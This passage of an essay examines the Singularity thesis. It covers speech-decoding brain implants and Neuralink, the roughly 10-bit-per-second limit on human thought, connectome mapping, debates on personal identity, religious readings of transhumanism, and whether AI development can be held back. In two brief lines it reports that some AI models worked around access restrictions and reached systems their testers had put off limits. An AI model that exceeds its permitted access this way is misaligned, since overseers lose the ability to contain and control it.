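5. **Better thinking.** The person must think better, and not merely reach a computer faster.

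### Reading speech from the brain

Reading has advanced furthest, in trials with people whom disease or injury has paralysed. One of them, Casey Harrell, has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which weakens the muscles but left his thinking clear. Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes each in the part of his brain that controls speech. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe how the system works:

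1. Harrell tries to say a sentence.
2. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which speech sounds he is attempting.
3. A language model turns the sounds into the likeliest words from a vocabulary of 125,000.
4. The words appear on a screen, and a computer can speak them in a copy of his old voice.

Brown University's *Brain-computer interface allows man with ALS to ‘speak’ again* (2024) summarises the trial's first report, in which Harrell used the system for 248 hours of conversation over 32 weeks. The later study followed him for almost two years. Once his carers had learned to set up the equipment, he could use it without researchers present. He used it at home for more than 3,800 hours, produced nearly two million words at an average of 56 a minute, and kept a full-time job.

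His speed rose from about 30 words a minute to more than 50 when he stopped trying to make sounds and just moved his face. The table compares this silent speech with earlier results from *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* and *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, a 2026 review.

| Result | Words per minute | Word errors |
|---|---|---|
| Person with ALS, 2023 | 62 | 23.8% |
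| Person with paralysed limbs and voice, 2023 | 78 | 25% |
| Harrell, copying sentences silently, 2026 | 50 | 3.5% |
| Harrell, copying sentences with sound, 2026 | 31 | Under 1% |

The main advance since 2023 has therefore been in accuracy and everyday use, not speed. Copying sentences is also easier than conversation. At home, Harrell rated 53% of his sentences as completely correct at first and another 26% as mostly correct, and he corrected 13% himself. His sentences averaged about 11 words, so if errors were spread evenly, about 94% of the words were right. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) reports that the researchers still need to test the system in more people and make it smaller and more durable.

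Other implants read attempted hand movements. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports on two participants who typed by trying to move their fingers. The faster one reached 22 words a minute, with errors in 1.6% of words.

All these systems decode attempted movements of the mouth or hands, and none can read what someone knows or believes. Harrell's 256 electrodes amount to one for every 336 million neurons in a human brain. That is enough for speech because the relevant activity is concentrated in a small area.

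### Neuralink's participants

Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, makes the best-known implant. A surgeon removes a small piece of skull, and a robot sews fine threads carrying electrodes into the brain. Human Progress reproduces a Reuters report that the company had 21 trial participants in January 2026, up from 12 the previous September. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a summary of the company's announcements updated in late October, still lists 21 participants.

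Able-bodied people using a mouse transmit 8 to 10 bits a second by Neuralink's measure. The company says several participants have reached that range and one has exceeded it. Some have typed at up to 40 words a minute by imagining movements of ten fingers, each assigned a letter. Neuralink reports that the device has caused no serious harm, but no health authority has approved it.

In October Neuralink announced that a participant in its speech trial had reached 75 words a minute. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) stresses that this was a prototype. The company's engineers also let the participant activate Musk's AI system, Grok, through the implant, without hands or voice.

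In *The Merge*, a profile of Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, Vance writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain". That overstates what the implant does. It lets Arbaugh, who has been paralysed from the neck down since 2016, move a cursor, send messages and play chess. Regaining control of a computer matters a great deal to him, but the implant doesn't change how he reasons about his next chess move.

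### Writing to the brain

The review of implants notes that speech interfaces send nothing back to the brain. Other devices do send signals to the nervous system. Cochlear implants stimulate the auditory nerve and have given many deaf people useful hearing. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, also cites brain stimulation that treats epilepsy and Parkinson's disease, and electrodes that gave a man a sense of touch, which helped him control a robotic arm.

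Implants for sight have a worse record. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reported that everyone with an electrode array in the eye had remained legally blind, and that the main companies making the arrays had closed. But in a 2025 trial of PRIMA, a newer retinal implant, 26 of the 32 people tested after a year could read letters noticeably better than before.

A sensation is much simpler than an ability, and Jiang doubts that anyone could write a skill directly into a brain. In Jiang's example, a device copies a pattern of activity from an expert pianist's brain into a beginner's. The pattern would be tuned to the expert's hands, muscles and hearing, and to the way she corrects mistakes. The beginner has different hands and would still need practice. Stimulation might speed up that practice, but instant skill would require the device to retrain the whole body.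 Jiang leaves open whether a device could write facts or abstract ideas, which don't depend on muscles in the same way. Kurzweil's merger requires some way to write skills or knowledge into a brain, and none of the devices above has done this.

### Delivery without brain surgery

Few healthy people would accept a hole in the skull to use an AI system they can already use on their phone, so several companies are looking for less invasive methods.

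Kurzweil advises Subsense, a Californian company with $27 million in funding. According to *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026), users would inhale charged nanoparticles like a nasal spray. A cap containing magnetic coils would then use the particles to read from neurons or stimulate them. The company is experimenting on mice, and the cap it showed in September 2026 was a non-working mock-up.

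Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, uses ultrasound. The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs* reports that the company has raised $252 million and hopes to reach more neurons than electrodes can, with less damage. Constantin (2026) reports in *The pieces are finally in place* that a smaller company, Bridge Neurotech, has raised $13.5 million to read the brain by ultrasound without surgery.

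Ultrasound can image deep tissue, but it usually detects changes in blood flow, which follow neural activity by a second or more. An electrode picks up the electrical signal itself within milliseconds. The companies have to overcome this trade-off between safety and detail.

Even if Subsense succeeded completely, it would not have built the nanobots Kurzweil predicts. Its particles would respond to magnets outside the head, whereas his robots would travel through capillaries, some of which are narrower than a red blood cell, and communicate with computers. If such robots are to be in ordinary use in the 2030s, researchers have at most 13 years to build them, test them in animals and prove them safe in people.

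### Ten bits per second

Musk says he is building Neuralink because people have a "bandwidth problem", in that their fingers are too slow to express what their brains can think. Zheng and Meister argue that the brain is slow too, estimating that people perceive, decide and act at only about 10 bits a second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

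Their main example is a fast typist:

1. She types 120 words a minute, which is 2 words a second.
2. At five characters a word, she makes 10 keystrokes a second.
3. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit. After "Happy birthd", for instance, the next two letters tell a reader almost nothing.
4. Her output is therefore 10 × 1, or 10 bits a second.

By the same calculation, Harrell's 56 words a minute come to about 4.7 bits a second, and Neuralink's 75 words a minute to about 6. A lecturer speaking at a comfortable 160 words a minute produces 13 bits a second, more than any of these implants.

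Zheng and Meister also looked for tasks in which the body could not limit how fast people process information. In one contest, players study a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so a player who memorises one takes in about 65 bits. One champion memorised the cube in about 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits a second, while hardly moving. By contrast, the light-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit more than a billion bits a second, nearly all of which the brain discards.

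The estimate is rough. Zheng and Meister's table runs from 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. It gives speech 39 bits a second, but that figure doesn't account for much of the context that makes words predictable. *From "um" to "yeah" (2024)*, which used a language model to account for context, measured real conversation at about 13 bits a second.

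The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the estimate leaves out the unconscious control of movement. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports their view that this control occupies most of the nervous system's neurons and carries most of its information. Someone who trips on a kerb, for example, makes dozens of rapid corrections without choosing any of them. But Sauerbrei told Zimmer (2024) in The New York Times that he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks, which are the tasks a merger with AI is supposed to improve.

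Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, quantifies the same objection. If 14 groups of joints can each take 10 positions, and the body updates them 10 times a second, describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits a second. This figure holds only if every position is equally likely and independent of the others. A walking person's next posture is highly predictable, like the next letter of an English word, so the true figure must be much lower.

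Nobody has measured thought directly, which is a more serious gap. Jiang points out that existing estimates are based on what people do with their natural bodies, so people might form plans faster than they can express them. The results from blindfolded cube-solvers suggest otherwise, but evidence from one kind of contest can't rule this out.

### Why more electrodes may not mean faster thought

Musk wrote in October 2026 that within a few years Neuralink's output will "vastly exceed" the fastest human speech or typing. Zheng and Meister had predicted that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, and said he could use a telephone instead.

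Both sides can cite real numbers because "bandwidth" has more than one meaning. Paradromics' *Think Fast* claims a transfer rate of over 200 bits a second for its implant. Jiang distinguishes how much information a device can carry, which this figure describes, from how much a person can deliberately express. As someone prepares a sentence, her brain may activate several candidate words before she chooses one. A better implant could detect them all, but only the chosen word becomes her speech, so a computer that sent every candidate would transmit more bits while communicating less of what she means.

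More electrodes still make decoding more accurate, and a computer that predicts the rest of a sentence can save its user many choices. Jiang expects large gains at first, especially for people with damaged nerves, and much smaller ones once the user's own decisions become the limit.

A slow link would not by itself prevent a gain in intelligence, because a short answer can depend on an enormous amount of computation. A navigator, for example, needs only a few bits to tell a driver to turn left. But a phone can deliver those bits as well as an implant can. Kurzweil told the audience at Subsense that he wants to merge the smartphone with the brain because separate devices slow people's access to AI. This supports merging as a convenience, but falls well short of supporting a millionfold increase in intelligence.

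Researchers could test whether an implant offers more than convenience by giving the same people hard problems, first with an AI system on a screen and then with the same system connected through an implant. If the implant improved their reasoning, and not only their speed, it would be the first real evidence for the kind of merger Kurzweil predicts. The trials described above instead aimed to restore abilities that people had lost.

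### Mapping and emulating a brain

Mind uploading would avoid a slow link between brain and computer by moving the whole mind into a computer. Researchers would need a map of the brain's wiring, called a connectome, and a working model of what each part does.

In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Researchers had cut the brain into about 7,000 slices and photographed them with an electron microscope. Software traced each neuron from slice to slice, and people spent about 33 person-years correcting its mistakes.

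In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about 84,000 neurons and 500 million connections. Before slicing the tissue, the researchers had recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare what the cells did with how they were connected.

| Brain or sample | Neurons | Times more in a human brain |
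|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, mapped in 1986 | 302 | 285 million |
| Fruit fly brain, mapped in 2024 | 139,255 | 618,000 |
| Cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, mapped in 2025 | About 84,000 | 1 million |
| Whole mouse brain, for comparison | About 70 million | 1,200 |

Between 1986 and 2024, the largest complete brain map grew about 460-fold, doubling roughly every 4.3 years. Mapping a human brain, with its 86 billion neurons, would take another 19 doublings, or about 83 years at that pace, putting it well past Kurzweil's 2045. This estimate relies on only two data points, though, and AI could greatly speed up the work by correcting the tracing that people now check by hand. Without any improvement, correcting the map of a human brain would take about 20 million person-years.

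Mapping neurons has become much cheaper, but not yet cheap enough to make mapping a human brain practical. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Niccolò Zanichelli and colleagues, puts the cost per neuron at about $16,500 for the roundworm and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

According to the report, brain emulation requires mapping the brain's wiring, recording how living neurons behave, and building models that reproduce that behaviour. The roundworm's wiring was mapped decades ago, but the map alone did not let anyone reproduce everything the worm does, because a connectome doesn't show the strength of each connection or how it changes with experience.

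A wiring diagram can still explain a surprising amount of behavior. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the fly's connectome into a very simple model, in which each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when they pass a threshold. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts to feed also fired. But the model can't learn, as a real fly does when it finds out where sugar is. An upload that couldn't form new memories would hardly count as a person surviving.

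### Whether the person survives

Someone considering an upload also needs to know whether the mind in the computer would be hers. Chalmers discusses this in the 2010 paper that contains his argument for superintelligence.

Chalmers first asks whether an upload would be conscious. He imagines surgeons replacing a patient's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did, until no neurons remain. The patient therefore behaves normally throughout. If the final brain is not conscious, then either consciousness vanished when a single neuron was replaced, or it faded slowly while the patient went on insisting that colours looked as bright as ever. Chalmers finds both hard to believe and concludes that consciousness would probably remain. The argument is strong if chips can do everything neurons do. But asking the patient couldn't confirm it, because the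 answers would be the same whether or not consciousness remained.

He then asks whether the upload would be the same person. If a machine scans Dave's brain without harming him and starts a copy, the copy is evidently someone else, since Dave is still there. Destroying Dave during the scan doesn't seem to turn the copy into him. Yet if surgeons replace 1% of his brain with artificial parts each month, it is natural to say after the first month that he is still Dave. The same seems true after every later month, and after 100 months his brain is entirely artificial. Chalmers therefore considers gradual uploading the safest kind.

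This conclusion assumes that many small steps don't add up to an important change, but sometimes they do. Removing one grain of sand never seems to destroy a heap, but removing all of them does.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that survival in this strict sense is not what matters. He imagined surgeons transplanting each half of his brain into a different body, so that two people wake up with his memories and character. He can't be both, because they are two people, and there is no reason to think he is one rather than the other. So he has not strictly survived. But if only one transplant had worked, most of us would say he had survived, and it is odd to say he died because the other one worked too.

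Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is psychological connection, which consists of memories, intentions and character that continue over time. On this view, an upload that shares all of these with Dave could give him everything that matters in survival, even if it is not strictly Dave.

Parfit's view supports Kurzweil less than it first appears to, because psychological connection comes in degrees. A mind a million times more intelligent than the person it grew from might remember its human life as faintly as an adult remembers one afternoon from early childhood. It might also share few of that person's intentions or tastes. In that case, Parfit's theory implies that little of what matters has survived, however gradual the change.

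The philosopher Susan Schneider allows that microchips might preserve consciousness but argues, in a passage reprinted in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), that after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you". Someone who enhances herself might therefore end her life without realising it. The enhanced mind would have her memories and sincerely report that the procedure had gone well, so neither it nor her family could discover that she had died.

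The enormous changes people survive between the ages of 4 and 40 don't answer Schneider, because those changes are slow and the same living body continues throughout. Chalmers's argument doesn't answer her either, because his chips do exactly what the old neurons did, while Kurzweil's merger is meant to make the brain do far more.

Schneider's argument shows that successful trials couldn't prove a merged person had survived, because her reports would sound the same whether or not she had. It doesn't show that she would die. Harrell can tell his doctors whether a sentence came out as he intended, but nobody could give comparable evidence of having remained the same person.

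### Whether merging would keep people relevant

Despite these doubts, some people favour merging because they fear that separate machines will outthink humans, and they believe people can avoid being displaced by sharing the machines' abilities. Musk has said that Neuralink's long-term purpose is to let people live in symbiosis with AI. Inc. Russia reports that in 2017 Altman predicted a merger between 2025 and 2075 and called it humanity's best hope of surviving superintelligent AI.

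The usual objection to merging is that the biological part would be the slow part. Zheng and Meister expect machines to think at thousands of bits a second. Suppose a merged person's machine half makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions a second. Her biological half, at 10 bits a second, could make at most 10 of them. If the machine waits for her to approve every decision, the pair takes 100 times as long as the machine would alone, and rivals without a human half will outcompete it. If the machine doesn't wait, it makes at least 99% of the decisions by itself.

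A person with an implant could still be in charge of a faster machine, because control doesn't require making every decision. One short sentence can redirect a company, and Jiang notes that someone solving a Rubik's cube chooses only which face to turn and leaves the details to trained hands. She could set the machine's goals if it reliably obeyed her and honestly reported what it was doing. But a separate AI would have to meet the same conditions, and a keyboard can carry 10 bits a second, so the implant adds very little to her control.

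Kurzweil's timetable also weakens the strategy of merging with AI. If AI becomes superintelligent in the 2030s, as predicted in the publisher's summary of his latest book, people will have to control it for years before the merger is complete.

Kurzweil does not mind if the biological part becomes insignificant. He told WNYC Studios that the non-biological portion of our intelligence will come to predominate, and he counts that portion as part of us. After a millionfold increase in intelligence, the original brain would supply about a millionth of the total. His strategy therefore depends on Schneider's question of whether the merged mind is still the person who chose to merge. If it is not, the merger has supplanted that person rather than preserved their place in the world.

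## Studies of the thesis as a belief, and whether its outcome is inevitable

People who hope to survive by merging with a machine want something that religions have long promised. Scholars of religion and critics of Silicon Valley have used this resemblance to explain why people find the Singularity thesis convincing and why so many regard its outcome as inevitable.

### Geraci's comparison with apocalyptic texts

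Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, compared books by Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world, including the Book of Revelation. Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, found the same story in both:

| | Ancient apocalyptic texts | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil makes good people suffer | Minds depend on bodies that learn slowly, forget and die |
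| What will end it, soon | God | The evolution of technology |
| The world to come | A kingdom free of evil | Cyberspace, and eventually a thinking universe |
| New bodies | Glorified, angelic ones | Robotic or virtual ones |
| The dead | Rise again | Return as detailed simulations |
| Why it is certain | God has ordained it | Evolution and accelerating returns lead there |

Kurzweil's future closely resembles the one in Revelation, but it has nothing like the judgement in which God separates the righteous from the wicked.

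Geraci then tried to show how far the belief had spread. In a survey promoted by robots.net and other outlets, 30% of the robotics enthusiasts who responded had read at least one book of this kind. But respondents may be unusually keen readers, and reading a book doesn't mean believing it. When Geraci visited the robotics institute at Carnegie Mellon, where Moravec had worked, many people there said they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims.

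He also counted a 2008 special report in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum as a sign of the belief's influence, although most of its contributors thought the Singularity was far off or impossible.

For Geraci, the most dramatic proof was Singularity University and the backing it had attracted. He inferred that Kurzweil had persuaded the backers that the Singularity and mind uploading were inevitable. His inference is doubtful, because even the school's first director had not read Kurzweil's books when he took the job.

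Geraci's evidence from Japan is more useful. When Japanese factories first installed robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them and workers offered flowers. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the buddha-nature, which everything shares in his tradition. Geraci admits that he needs much more data, but the example suggests that the technology does not determine the story people tell about it. Japanese engineers could build robots and welcome them into society without expecting to upload their minds into them.

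### Lanier's new religion of engineers

In 2010 the computer scientist Jaron Lanier published "The First Church of Robotics" in The New York Times. According to the passages in The Frailest Thing's *Jaron Lanier on the Religion of Singularity*, he thought engineers were as afraid of death as anyone else and had created a new religion to cope with it. He wrote that Singularity University "preaches" that the Internet will suddenly become superintelligent and take over the world. That prediction is closer to Vinge's idea of a network that wakes up than to anything in the school's courses.

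Lanier argued that people understand computers better when they regard them as passive tools. His example, quoted in MindBlog's *The first church of robotics* (2010), was the machine IBM built to play the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. If IBM had called it a new kind of search engine, he said, its engineers would have deserved just as much credit and the public would have better understood how to use it. This was good advice about a machine that answers questions, but it would be misleading about a modern agent that spends its user's money.

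In *The Myth Of AI*, a talk for the website Edge, Lanier (2014) developed the comparison with religion into an argument about power. Translation software depends on examples from millions of human translators, who keep supplying new ones as language changes. If people think of the software as an independent mind, they overlook the translators, who receive nothing for their examples while the owners of the computers grow rich. He compared this to telling labourers that a pyramid serves a god when it really serves the priests.

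He also asked his audience to imagine cheap drones that kill people at random. He argued that it makes little difference to the victims whether teenagers or an AI system sent them, so society should control the drones instead of worrying about the algorithm. The UK test of Mythos 5 partly supports him, because the model could not have reached a real software project without internet access. But other Claude models have worked around restrictions on their access, so the algorithm matters too.

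Lanier's best argument against inevitability is that accelerating research can't be used to predict when we will fully understand the brain, because nobody knows how far away that is. Four days later, MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014) replied that the usual case for AI as a threat to human existence does not assume exponential progress. Lanier's objection therefore counts against Kurzweil's predicted dates but not against MIRI's warnings.

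Diamandis also took part in the Edge exchange. In *AI… bring it on*, a newsletter from the following May, Diamandis (2015) called AI "a massive opportunity for humanity, not a threat". Within a few lines, his definition of AI moved from a computer that answers questions to one that makes decisions and acts on them. He did not treat this change from tool to agent as important.

### Transhumanism as a secular faith

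In *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith*, Tirosh-Samuelson (2012) divides transhumanism into two strands. The first is the effort to improve people now, for example with drugs or gene therapy, which she considers straightforwardly secular. The second is the hope for immortality inside computers, which she finds full of religious themes. The part of the Singularity thesis about humans merging with AI belongs mainly to the second strand.

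Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, a historian of Jewish thought, traces transhumanism to the biologist Julian Huxley, who named it in 1957, thirty years after he published *Religion Without Revelation*. Like traditional believers, transhumanists seek perfection and expect history to lead to a better world, but they rely on technology rather than prayer and moral discipline.

Tirosh-Samuelson accepts that whether transhumanism is a religion depends on how one defines religion. The New Atlantis points out that biblical religion is about a God who created the world and expects people to behave in certain ways, and that most transhumanists believe in no such God. Geraci defines religion much more broadly, as any attempt to work out what it means to be human in relation to what is above and below us, which might include a debate about animal rights.

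In *Transhumanist Religious Experience*, Horváth and Lovász (2026) draw on the psychologist William James, who defined religion by what individuals feel in the presence of something they consider divine. James held that mystical experiences are brief and hard to put into words, and that they seem to reveal a truth and to come from outside the person. Some transhumanists may have such experiences, but executives who learn about exponential growth at a five-day course probably do not.

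A few people literally combine AI and worship. Epstein, in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, describes Way of the Future, a church that the former Google engineer Anthony Levandowski registered for the worship of an AI god. He closed it in 2021, then revived it in 2023 and said a "couple thousand people" were joining him. Epstein also interviewed Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist who regards the singularity and the Christian resurrection of the dead as the same thing. These groups are tiny, and most people who expect superintelligence don't worship it.

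### Eugenics, wealth and salvation

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, made a harsher case in 2024, grouping seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) reports that they studied the writings of the movements' leading figures, press investigations of the money linking their organisations, and histories of eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* lists Singularity University under singularitarianism.

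Gebru and Torres argue that the drive to build artificial general intelligence grew out of Anglo-American eugenics. Their clearest link is Huxley, an early transhumanist who was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, adds that the prejudices of eugenics survive in the movement and that companies talk of benefiting humanity to avoid responsibility for present harm.

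Brennan replies in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that the acronym treats people who share some ideas as if they shared all of them. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because he expects AI to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks any delay will cause deaths. Brennan accepts that both assume human minds aren't unique and that AI will largely determine the future. Torres similarly wrote in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that the two camps want much the same future and disagree mainly about how likely AI is to destroy humanity first. The acronym is therefore more useful for identifying shared assumptions than for predicting what any particular person believes or does.

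One of Gebru and Torres's arguments is about engineering and doesn't depend on the history, including Huxley's part in it. They say that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, because there is no list of what it should and shouldn't do. They recommend building systems for well-defined purposes instead.

In *More Everything Forever*, the science writer Adam Becker (2025) puts more weight on wealth, presenting the technology billionaires' plans for immortality and superintelligence as a matter of "oligarchic power". According to Kirkus Reviews, he blames groupthink for spreading an "ideology of technological salvation" among investors and executives. A reviewer quoted by Book Marks objects that most technologists are not as blinkered as Becker sometimes suggests.

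According to Grossman's (2025) review of *More Everything Forever*, Becker also expects Moore's law to end and considers artificial general intelligence a very long way off at best. That forecast now looks much less plausible, because AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics and sped up research at the companies that build them. Becker's account of why billionaires like the idea could be correct even if he is wrong about the technology.

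### What a belief's origin can show

Singularity University's founders rejected the comparison with religion. Bob Richards told Popular Science that the school was "not a religion" but an academic institution. The school's courses support his claim better than Kurzweil's books do, because Kurzweil, as Geraci points out, described his work as a spiritual quest and wrote that people need a new religion. In *One Half of an Argument*, an earlier reply to Lanier published by Edge, Kurzweil wrote that science cannot settle questions about consciousness and that this leaves a role for philosophy, "which we sometimes call religion".

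Even if the thesis began as a religious hope, it could still be true. Hughes, in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, traces the wish to transform human life back to religious prophecy and magical medicine. Vaccines work, even though people had hoped for miraculous cures for thousands of years before them. The thesis's link with eugenics doesn't disprove it either. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, two leading eugenicists, developed the statistics of correlation, which epidemiologists routinely use.

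Usefulness to a seller doesn't make a claim false either. A man who sells umbrellas profits when people expect rain, and sometimes it rains.

These studies affect how much weight other people's confidence deserves. If fear of death or hope of profit would lead someone to believe in the Singularity whatever the evidence, that person's belief is not evidence for it. Discounting the belief removes a reason to accept the thesis but does not show that the thesis is false. To show that, critics would have to examine the machines themselves.

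### Three arguments that the outcome is destined

Sherbert (2024), a dissertation on transhumanism, counts faith in a predetermined future among the Christian ideas the movement has kept. Believers also make secular arguments that the outcome is inevitable.

Kurzweil points out that the price of computing fell steadily through two world wars and the Great Depression, and he reasons that if those upheavals couldn't disturb the trend, little else will. But none of them was an attempt to stop computing. Armies wanted computers, and the Second World War produced Colossus to break German codes and ENIAC to calculate the paths of shells. The trend shows that progress in computing can continue through general disorder, but the major powers have never deliberately tried to halt it.

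Competition is a more serious argument. In an essay excerpted in MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, the AI researcher Joscha Bach predicted that once generally intelligent machines are feasible, every large company and government will have to build and use them or face extinction. Vinge had made much the same argument. The way to test it is to look for technologies that people gave up even though they offered a large advantage.

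Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture makes the broader claim that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. This may well be right, but it supports the Singularity thesis less than it seems to. The conjecture gives no date, so a capability that takes 10,000 years would satisfy it. It also concerns what people will be able to do, and they could learn how to build a superintelligence but decide not to hand the world over to it.

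The conjecture is almost impossible to refute, since its defenders can say that any missing technology will come later. Bostrom himself doesn't treat the future as fixed. In *Superintelligence*, he recommends delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, which assumes that people can influence the order in which technologies arrive.

### Technologies that people held back

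Human cloning is the best-known case of restraint. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and Chinese scientists announced two cloned monkeys in 2018. Nobody has produced a confirmed cloned human. Many countries ban human cloning, although the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration against it in 2005.

| Technology | Evidence of restraint | Limits of restraint |
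|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | No confirmed birth in nearly 30 years since Dolly | Work on cloned animals and embryos continued |
| Gene-edited babies | China imprisoned the scientist responsible for the first ones | Three such children had already been born |
| Biological weapons | The United States gave them up in 1969, and a treaty banned them in 1972 | The Soviet Union secretly kept a huge programme |
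| Nuclear weapons | Nine countries have them, though President Kennedy feared in 1963 that up to 25 might by the 1970s | Those nine still have thousands |

Cloning is a weak test of the argument from competition because there was little to compete for. A cloned child gives a government no military advantage and takes as long to grow up as any other child. The procedure was also dangerous, since Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 cloned eggs.

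Nuclear weapons are a much better test. Sweden had the skill to build them and gave up its programme in the 1960s. South Africa built six and dismantled them around 1990. Both countries gave up perhaps the greatest military advantage a state can have, which shows that states can sometimes resist competitive pressure. But neither was in a direct race with a nuclear rival at the time. The United States and the Soviet Union were in such a race, and they built tens of thousands of warheads.

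AI resembles the harder cases. Companies earn money from each improvement long before they reach superintelligence, so stopping means giving up profits now. Cloning has a clear line that nobody should cross, the transfer of a cloned embryo into a womb, but AI has no equivalent because each new model is only somewhat more capable than the last. Unlike a warhead, a trained model can be copied by anyone who steals its weights.

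AI may be easier to control than cloning in one respect. Training the most advanced models takes enormous data centres full of chips from a handful of manufacturers, while a laboratory can clone an embryo in a single room. Inspectors could look for these data centres much as they look for uranium enrichment plants. But this advantage will shrink as better algorithms allow people to train a given model with fewer chips.

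Restraint can stop short of giving up AI. In another of the essays that MIRI excerpted, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich divides an intelligence explosion into four steps. A system experiments on the world, discovers useful patterns, designs new algorithms or machines, and gives these creations the autonomy and resources to do the same. He considers only the last step dangerous and would limit the resources that automated designers can pass on. He thought this would be easy, because engineers do it whenever they test a new device. The incidents of 2026 suggest that it is harder than he expected, since some of the models reached systems that their testers had meant to put off limits.

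### Current attempts to choose

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. The signatories included Bengio, fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and public figures as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

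The statement shows that people who understand the technology well do not accept that its outcome is settled. It has no legal force, and the leading companies have kept building more capable models. A binding version would need a way for inspectors to recognise a superintelligence before someone finished building it.

Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November 2026 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. This asks for less than the 2025 statement, because countries could manage the risks of superintelligence while still allowing companies to build it, and is therefore more likely to win agreement. The details of the oversight would matter, since the treaty on biological weapons had no inspectors and the Soviet Union broke it for years.

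### How a forecast can help to bring itself about

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy with the example of a healthy bank. A rumour spreads that the bank is about to fail, customers rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because they believed the rumour.

Moore's law held partly because chip companies planned around it. From the 1990s, they published shared roadmaps that set out what manufacturers and their suppliers would have to achieve to keep the doubling on schedule. A company that expected its rivals to keep up had to spend whatever it took to do the same. The smooth curve that Kurzweil cites as evidence of a natural law is therefore partly a result of this planning.

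Belief in the Singularity has also influenced who builds AI. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met Peter Thiel through the 2010 Singularity Summit, and his fund became an early investor in their company, DeepMind. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI that December, which created a rival to Google and put more pressure on other developers to move quickly.

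Belief in a forecast can attract money and speed up research without making the forecast come true, though, since the technology may be impossible. Geraci credits campaigning by Kurzweil and others with persuading the US Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology, but the nanobots Kurzweil promised still don't exist.

A forecast can also help to prevent what it predicts. Kennedy's fear that there would be 25 nuclear powers was one reason governments negotiated the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Warnings about superintelligence could work the same way if people treat them as a reason to act. People who hear only that the outcome is inevitable have no reason to try to prevent it.

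### Whether replacement would be bad

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks people should prepare for AI to succeed them and welcome it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that humanity has no single authority that could decide to stop this. He also argued that researchers will work out how intelligence works and go beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will eventually gain the most power. He acknowledged that the successors might be enhanced humans.

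The claim that AI will supplant or absorb humanity is a prediction, and a prediction can't show that an outcome is good. Everyone dies eventually, but that doesn't excuse murder. The moral case for the outcome needs other premises, and Moravec and Sutton have some serious ones. A life is presumably valuable for what it contains, such as knowledge, love and happiness, and not for the material it is made of. If machines could have more of these than people do, preferring humans merely because they are human looks like prejudice, and keeping such minds as permanent servants would be worse.

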